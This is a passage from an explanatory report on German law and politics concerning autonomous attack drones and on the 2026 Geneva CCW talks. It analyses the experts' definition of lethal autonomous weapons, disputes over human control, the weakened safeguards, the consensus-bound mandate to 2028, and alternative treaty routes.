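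There are good objections to applying the judgment this way. The court ruled on operations outside war and left open what applies during war. The passengers were also innocent, whereas humanitarian law permits attacks on enemy soldiers. And artillery kills people whom the gunner never saw, yet nobody regards it as a violation of dignity. Supporters of the dignity argument have to explain why it is worse to be killed because a machine selected you than to be killed by a shell that wasn't aimed at anyone in particular. One possible answer is that the software sorts people into those who will die and those who won't, which a shell does not do. The court has not decided whether that difference is great enough to make a weapon unconstitutional.

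If the argument is right, it counts heavily against automatic suppressive fire at people and hardly at all against missile defence. A drone that hunts tanks is in between, because it selects a vehicle but kills the crew inside. The argument also has practical consequences under German military law, because a soldier doesn't commit disobedience by refusing an order that violates human dignity. An operator might one day refuse to activate such a weapon and leave a court to decide whether the refusal was lawful.

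#### The right to life

Article 2 of Germany's Basic Law protects life, and fundamental rights bind German authorities abroad too, as the Constitutional Court held in 2020 in a case about foreign surveillance. In war, the right to life plausibly requires Germany to take the precautions of humanitarian law seriously and investigate deaths that may have been unlawful. It can't forbid all killing by soldiers, because then the Bundeswehr couldn't defend the country. The duty to protect life also covers German sailors and soldiers. If a ship would probably sink with manual defences but would survive with automatic ones, that duty supports using the automatic ones.

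In July 2025 the court ruled on how far Germany must protect people abroad from *another* state's drones. Two men from Yemen complained that the United States used its base at Ramstein, in western Germany, for drone strikes. They lost, but the court accepted that Germany can have a concrete duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient connection to German state power and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Christian Marxsen* lists a journal article on the judgment by Marxsen and Alexander Wentker.

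The judgment has limited relevance to the HX-2 and the Virtus, because Germany would be the attacker when using these drones and its own duties would apply directly. It could matter more if Germany passed target data to an ally whose drones attack without human confirmation. A danger of systematic violations would then be hard to show, since a few wrong strikes would probably not be enough.

#### Parliament

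The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's approval to send armed forces into combat abroad. In an emergency, the government can send them first and seek approval afterwards. The Bundestag can't amend the request, so it couldn't add a requirement that a soldier confirm every drone strike. Members could threaten to vote no unless the government added one, but few would want to do that if a German brigade were already under attack.

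Parliament would have more influence if it passed a law in peacetime. Under German constitutional law, parliament itself must regulate matters that are essential to fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that whether a machine may select people to kill is clearly such a matter, and that a department head in the ministry shouldn't settle it alone. The government could answer that the Constitutional Court has traditionally left it wide discretion in defence. In 1984, for example, the court let it agree to the stationing of American nuclear missiles without a separate law. The government would probably win such a case today, but passing a law would still mean that members debated the question in public and that a later minister couldn't change the rules alone.

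### The parties and the army

The SPD is divided. It governs with the CDU/CSU, and its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, heads the ministry that wrote the concept. According to *Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen* (2026), the SPD member of parliament Ralf Stegner called in December 2026 for clearer rules on the Bundeswehr's use of autonomous weapons, with the concept in mind. His demand is more moderate than a ban, and it addresses a weakness, since the ministry declined to tell Correctiv which decisions are reserved for humans.

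The Erhard Eppler Circle, a group named after a Social Democrat who was prominent in the peace movement, goes further. Writing for the circle in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen*, Fersen (2026) said that Germany has not ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and that the military chain of force belongs exclusively in human hands. If "exclusively" covers every link in the chain, the circle's position would also rule out the automatic defences that protect ships from missiles. A rule limited to attacks on people, or on anything with people inside it, would keep most of what the circle wants and still let ships use automatic defences against supersonic missiles.

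The CDU-affiliated foundation's argument that only AI can stop AI closely fits the concept, although the foundation doesn't speak for the party. Supporters of autonomy sometimes overlook that this argument is limited, because repelling a drone attack mostly means shooting at drones, which is a much easier case than selecting tanks or soldiers as targets.

The Left Party has pushed hardest for explanations. In 2020 the government answered a question from the party, and Correctiv now uses that answer as a standard. Nicole Gohlke, a member of the party, commissioned the Research Services' opinion. The party opposes attack drones in general, so a more precise concept probably wouldn't persuade it to support them. But its questions are useful even to people who want the army to have the drones, because the government has had to put its position in writing to answer them.

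In October 2026, members of the AfD, the largest opposition party, submitted a formal question about protecting surrendering soldiers, combatants and civilians when armies use armed unmanned systems, according to the Bundestag's *Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026). Their earlier question about drone swarms, recorded in a Bundestag paper, instead reflected a worry that human control could weaken German defences. The two concerns are compatible, because a state can allow software to shoot down hundreds of drones and still require a person to look before a weapon fires at someone who may be surrendering.

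The army describes human control to the public in simpler terms than the ministry's concept does. On its website, the Bundeswehr (2026) says that people will continue to make the important decisions, that AI systems will support them, and that forces which use AI effectively have an advantage in combat. A reader would probably conclude that a soldier chooses every target. Under the concept, however, the important decision may be the one an officer makes before launch, when setting the area, the time limit and the type of target.

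## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in 2026

Germany has no treaty on autonomous weapons to follow, because the states that have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 have never agreed to write one. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a text about what the weapons are and how people should control them. In November a conference did not agree to turn that text into a binding treaty, but it gave the experts two more years.

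### The CCW and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. States adopted it in 1980 as a framework and add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state can choose which protocols to join. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be a new protocol, so Russia or the United States could let others adopt it and then stay out.

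They can also block the treaty, because the CCW's members decide by consensus and a proposal passes only if nobody objects. A state may have reasons to block even a treaty it would never join, since the treaty could bind its allies, stigmatize the weapons and eventually influence what courts regard as law for everyone.

The CCW's last protocol dates from 2003, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), an article for the advocacy group Lex International. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the CCW has produced no new laws regulating weapons for 30 years. These claims can both be right, because the 2003 protocol mainly obliges states to clear unexploded munitions after a war, while the last new rules on weapons themselves, on blinding lasers and mines, date from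 1995 and 1996.

Many supporters of a treaty want it to have two parts. The first would ban some autonomous weapons, such as those whose effects nobody can predict or limit. The second would restrict all the others, for instance by limiting the area and duration of their use and the types of target. A drone that searches an evacuated forest for seven minutes would probably fall under the second part. The Research Services cited only campaigners for this approach, but in September France and Spain told the other CCW members that the experts' text follows it.

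### From the first meetings to a draft

CCW members agreed in 2013 to hold informal meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017 and produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The mandate expressly left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or voluntary guidelines, so the experts had to draft possible rules before that was decided.

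Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 and kept revising it. The experts met for 30 days over three years. Other CCW business fared worse. The members' meeting in November 2025 was cut from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Support for the draft still grew. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 had said so, including 66 CCW members, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

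### What the September text covers

The experts' report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, is dated Friday 4 September, but Fersen writes that the agreement came early on Saturday. The chair had proposed on Friday to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its last day.

Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that work together. The combination must be "capable" of performing all three critical functions without its operator intervening, and the attack must kill people. Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

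The word "capable" matters most for the German drones. Before the group adopted the report, the chair stated for the record that the word applies to the whole description, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. A weapon's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant. An HX-2 that always waits for its operator would therefore meet the description if its software could also attack without waiting. If Calibre Defence is right that only a software rule makes the HX-2 wait, the drone may count as a lethal autonomous weapon system even on flights where a soldier confirms every target.

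The meaning of "capable" is less clear. A drone with a menu option for attacking without confirmation surely counts, and one that needs a key from the manufacturer to unlock that option probably does too. A drone that lacks the code but could receive it in an update probably doesn't, because otherwise almost any drone with a camera and a warhead would count.

The chair also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". The soldiers who plan or carry out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for instance by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon picks objects from it, the exception doesn't apply. The cases from the dispute about lost links then come out like this:

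| Attack | Who or what selects the target | Does the exception apply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The link fails during a dive onto a tank the operator has confirmed | The operator | Yes |
| Five drones divide up five tanks the operator has confirmed | The operator | Yes |
| An officer sends a drone after the tank platoon that scouts have found at a crossroads | The officer | Probably, while the platoon stays together |
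| A drone searches a forest for any tank | The software | No |

The exception fits badly with the capability test because the test depends on what the drone can do, while the exception depends on how soldiers use it on a given day. An HX-2 that can search for any tank is capable of autonomous attacks, but if soldiers send it to attack one particular platoon, that attack seems to fall under the exception. The chair asked states to read the sentences "together and consistently", which doesn't resolve the conflict. A future treaty would have to resolve it, because an army needs to know whether the rules apply to the drones it buys or only to some of their missions.

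The UN description also contradicts the German defence ministry's definition, which covers only weapons intended primarily for use against persons. The chair recorded that the experts had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose or primary function. A drone that hunts tanks without an operator meets the UN description because it kills their crews, but it doesn't meet the German definition. Germany accepted the UN text in September, a few weeks after the ministry published its own definition.

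Sari raises a further problem concerning software such as Clarity. Earlier drafts required the parts of an autonomous weapon to be "functionally integrated", while the final text only requires them to operate together. His example is a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so under the old wording the station would hardly have counted as part of the weapon. Under the new wording, a reconnaissance drone, a targeting program and an attack drone might together form one autonomous weapon, even if their roles change from one attack to the next. They might then all need an Article 36 review. In den Bosch said the new phrase means the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and his doubt seems justified because the change removed the word that set a limit.

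### Human judgement and control

The report calls for control and human judgement over autonomous weapons to ensure that their use is lawful. Italy noted with approval that people can exercise these "directly or indirectly", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Indirect control presumably includes setting the area, time limit and type of target before launch. If so, the text is compatible with the German ministry's view that control doesn't always require a person to act during the attack. Turkey said for the record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control.

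The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In September 2026 the United States, Brazil and Singapore referred to "control and human judgement" when they described the final report. That order may matter, because "human" then clearly applies only to judgement. This would suit the United States, which prefers "judgment" to "control". But transcripts of speeches are weak evidence of the report's exact wording, and France still spoke of human control.

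The experts removed or failed to agree on several safeguards. The table compares the December draft with what delegations said about the final report a week after adopting it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final report, according to delegations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Their use is prohibited | Brazil: the report doesn't recognise this prohibition |
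| Changes to a weapon's targeting functions | States should review significant changes | France and the United States: still needs work |
| Weapons that alter their own mission parameters | States should prevent significant changes without a human | France: absent |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Cuba and Panama: absent |

The missing rule on modified weapons probably matters most to the Bundeswehr, because its drones will receive new targeting software for years. Article 36 still applies to Germany, but a common standard for which updates need a new review would have helped.

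Brazil also complained that the experts had cut the references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which it said all earlier versions had contained. This isn't quite right, since the December draft doesn't use these words. But the August 2026 draft did, and ICRC (2026) supported them as a way to implement the ban on indiscriminate attacks. So states added these requirements in 2026 and dropped them within months.

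Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental changes at the last minute. Fersen, citing Reuters, says the United States and Russia pressed for softer wording into the night, and that the United States mainly wanted more room on human judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work, including the definition. Sari's analysis shows that the definition became broader in at least one respect, so van Rooijen's complaint is more convincing for the safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concludes more calmly that the report doesn't reflect all the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

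The report isn't binding. The experts recommended that the November conference endorse their text and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue.

### Four proposals for the next mandate

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty immediately. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the responsible committee, proposed a slower version of this plan on 23 October. Løvold describes both plans. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports the American counterproposal made at the start of the conference.

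| Proposal | Time | Intended result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | 25 days of negotiation in 2027 | A draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer | 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 | A draft protocol by 2028 |
| United States | Five years | Voluntary guidelines |
| Adopted on 21 November | Report due in 2028 | An instrument that may or may not be binding |

On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The resolution referred only to "an instrument", so the 163 states did not necessarily all want a treaty. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The Guardian put the number pushing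 for a new law at more than 100. Even the lower figure is a large majority of the states that take an interest in the subject, but the size of a majority doesn't matter under the consensus rule.

### The conference and its outcome

The conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Citing a Politico article, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and blocked formal negotiations all week, so the diplomats negotiated informally. They announced a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

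Under the new mandate, states are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The expert group will continue the work and report in 2028. Politico found no mention of a legally binding instrument in the decision, and the Guardian reported that the result may not carry any legal obligations.

States neither agreed to negotiate a binding treaty nor ruled one out, but they did adopt a new mandate, so reports that the talks "collapsed" are right about the treaty but not about the conference as a whole. The mandate goes slightly further than the previous one. From 2024 to 2026 the experts had to formulate *elements* of an instrument, and now they have to "elaborate" the instrument itself. The General Assembly used the same word in 2019 when it set up the committee that wrote the UN convention on cybercrime, which is a treaty. But that committee was instructed to write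 a convention, and the CCW's experts have no such instruction.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is a more accurate headline than most. NPR's conclusion that the weapons will remain "unregulated" for at least two years is overstated, because the law of war already applies to them.

The phrase "by consensus" may be the most important part of the mandate, because any member can block the text in 2028, just as any member could block the treaty mandate in November. Countries such as Brazil and Ireland still accepted the compromise because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

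### Who blocked what

Reports differ on which countries were opposed. According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian attributed the failure to Russian objections. The first version of CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) named the United States, Russia and Israel, but CNA later removed Israel. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

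These accounts probably describe different things. Russia blocked the proceedings by objecting to the agenda and to observers. Both Russia and the United States openly opposed a treaty mandate. In September, Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussions, and the United States proposed five years for voluntary guidelines, which would have ruled out a treaty for that period. The other states seem to have resisted more quietly. Turkey said in September that the experts' work shouldn't become the basis for a binding instrument, so the diplomats are right about Turkey. The British, Japanese and South Korean statements that month were much vaguer and mainly stressed consensus. None of these four states voted against the General Assembly resolution, but it was easy not to oppose, because it left open whether the instrument would be binding.

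Russia and the United States would each probably have prevented a treaty mandate even if the other had given way. Blaming Russia alone is therefore misleading, even though its tactics were the most obstructive.

### Germany in September and November

In September Germany called the experts' text an "excellent result", given how far apart the positions had been. It would have liked additional elements, but didn't name them. It wanted the next stage to include work on "a meaningful instrument". At the same meeting, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand explicitly asked for a mandate to negotiate, but Germany did not. Germany had written a working paper with Belgium, France and Singapore on the options for continuing the talks.

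In November Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Politico. France wanted a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts. The compromise is close to what Germany had asked for.

Germany appears to have retreated from its earlier position. Fersen notes that the government had supported a legally binding protocol in 2024. By April 2026 it told the Bundestag that it wanted to ban only fully autonomous systems beyond human control, a category that includes few if any real weapons. Germany's former partners have also proposed a treaty without it. Six of the seven states behind the proposal had once signed the joint paper on human control with Germany.

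Germany may also have chosen the vaguer phrase for tactical reasons. Everyone knew that Russia and the United States would reject a protocol, and a mediator who wants to keep them negotiating has to use words they can accept. But other states that wanted a binding treaty said so first and compromised at the end, whereas Germany seems to have started from the compromise. That made a binding result a little less likely, though it probably didn't change the outcome, given the Russian and American vetoes.

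### Does existing law suffice?

Russia told the other members in September that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It added that such weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. The United States wants to clarify how existing rules apply and let states share their practices voluntarily. India warned against stigmatising new technology and pointed out that states face different security situations.

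These states are right that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. An army breaks that law if it releases a drone over a farming district without knowing what it will hit. A treaty that only repeated this would add little.

One argument for a treaty is moral and doesn't depend on gaps in existing law. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses a moral line, and that better technology can't fix this. Existing law permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers and doesn't clearly prescribe who or what must select them, so anyone who agrees with Hinds needs a new rule, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. One possible reply is that a dead soldier's family gains nothing from knowing that a human chose him. Another 30 days of meetings between legal experts can't resolve this ethical disagreement.

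The campaign Stop Killer Robots bases its case more on accountability. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control, and that this requires them to understand how a weapon functions. Opponents answer that commanders are already responsible, and Hinds agrees with them on that point. But when several people each contribute a small mistake to a wrong strike, the existing rules may leave nobody to convict. A treaty could require training, records and tests that would make it easier to find out what went wrong, though it wouldn't automatically make anyone guilty.

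The third argument concerns uniformity. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". Existing law differs between states because several important military powers, including the United States, India, Israel and Turkey, never joined Additional Protocol I. Article 36 of the Protocol requires Germany to review the HX-2, but it doesn't bind Turkey, which exports armed drones to many countries. In September, Turkey declared that each state would carry out legal reviews according to its own obligations. A new treaty could give states outside the Protocol duties that Germany has had for decades.

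The removal of the ban on autonomous weapons with effects that users can't limit from the September text also counts against the claim that existing law suffices. If it did, states that hold this view should have had no trouble restating that law in a non-binding document, and Brazil regards the ban as part of existing law. Opponents could defend the removal on the narrow ground that the draft went further than existing law. Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits attacks with effects that the attacker can't *limit* as the law requires, while the draft would also have prohibited effects that users can't *anticipate*. For a weapon that selects its own targets, that addition may be the most useful part of the ban.

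Singapore made the best practical case for waiting. It also hopes for binding rules, but argued that a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states that develop these weapons stayed out. The ICRC and the campaigners reply that waiting has drawbacks too. Before the conference, the ICRC asked for binding rules within a year. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that autonomous weapons are likely to spread because individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build them. A treaty between states wouldn't stop criminals from building these weapons, although export rules might make it harder for them to buy finished drones.

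### Routes outside the CCW

States that want a treaty don't need the CCW's permission. They can use at least two other routes, and they have taken both before.

The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, so no state has a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty. Its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. States that stay out of a treaty at first sometimes join later, as China did in 2020 after abstaining from the vote.

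A group of willing states can also negotiate outside the UN. Canada led such talks after the CCW agreed on only weak rules for landmines in 1996, and governments signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines in Ottawa the next year. Norway led similar talks on cluster munitions, which produced a ban in 2008. Germany joined both treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

In September, Panama mentioned a further possibility: under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. A single state could then not block the start of negotiations, but the conference would probably still need consensus to adopt the text.

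The 163 votes of October would be far more than enough in the General Assembly, but not every state that supports a CCW process will support one elsewhere. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said that a treaty couldn't wait indefinitely. Many states will probably let the experts work until 2028 before they seriously consider another forum. The new mandate therefore also helps opponents, because until then it will be harder to argue that the CCW has failed.

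### A treaty without the main military powers

A treaty on autonomous weapons could have legal force in Germany if Germany joined, even if Russia and the United States did not. Such a treaty would not stop Russian drones from choosing their own targets in Ukrainian cities. The Bundestag would have to approve it, and the defence ministry could no longer change the rules on human control through an internal regulation. Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall would have to design their drones to comply, and buyers in other member states would expect the same.

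The military disadvantage to Germany would depend on the wording of any agreement. A ban on autonomous attacks against people would hardly affect the drones that the army is buying to destroy tanks. If every target needed human confirmation, a jammed HX-2 could not attack a newly found tank, while a Russian drone in the same position could. Such a rule would also make some existing ship defences illegal, and few governments on NATO's eastern border would sign an agreement that included it.

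The Ottawa treaty banning landmines shows the risk of an arms treaty without Russia. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Poland and Finland left it in 2025 and early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never given up its mines. Lithuania, where the German brigade testing the drones is stationed, also recently left the treaty on cluster munitions because Russia had not joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to leave Lithuania confident that it could still defend itself.

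Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch soldiers destroy them, but the difference between a lawful drone and a banned one may be a single software setting. This problem would remain even if every military power joined. Attack logs, such as those Helsing says Clarity keeps, could help investigators after a suspicious strike if the army hands them over. Members of a smaller treaty could at least agree, without Russia's consent, to share such records with one another.
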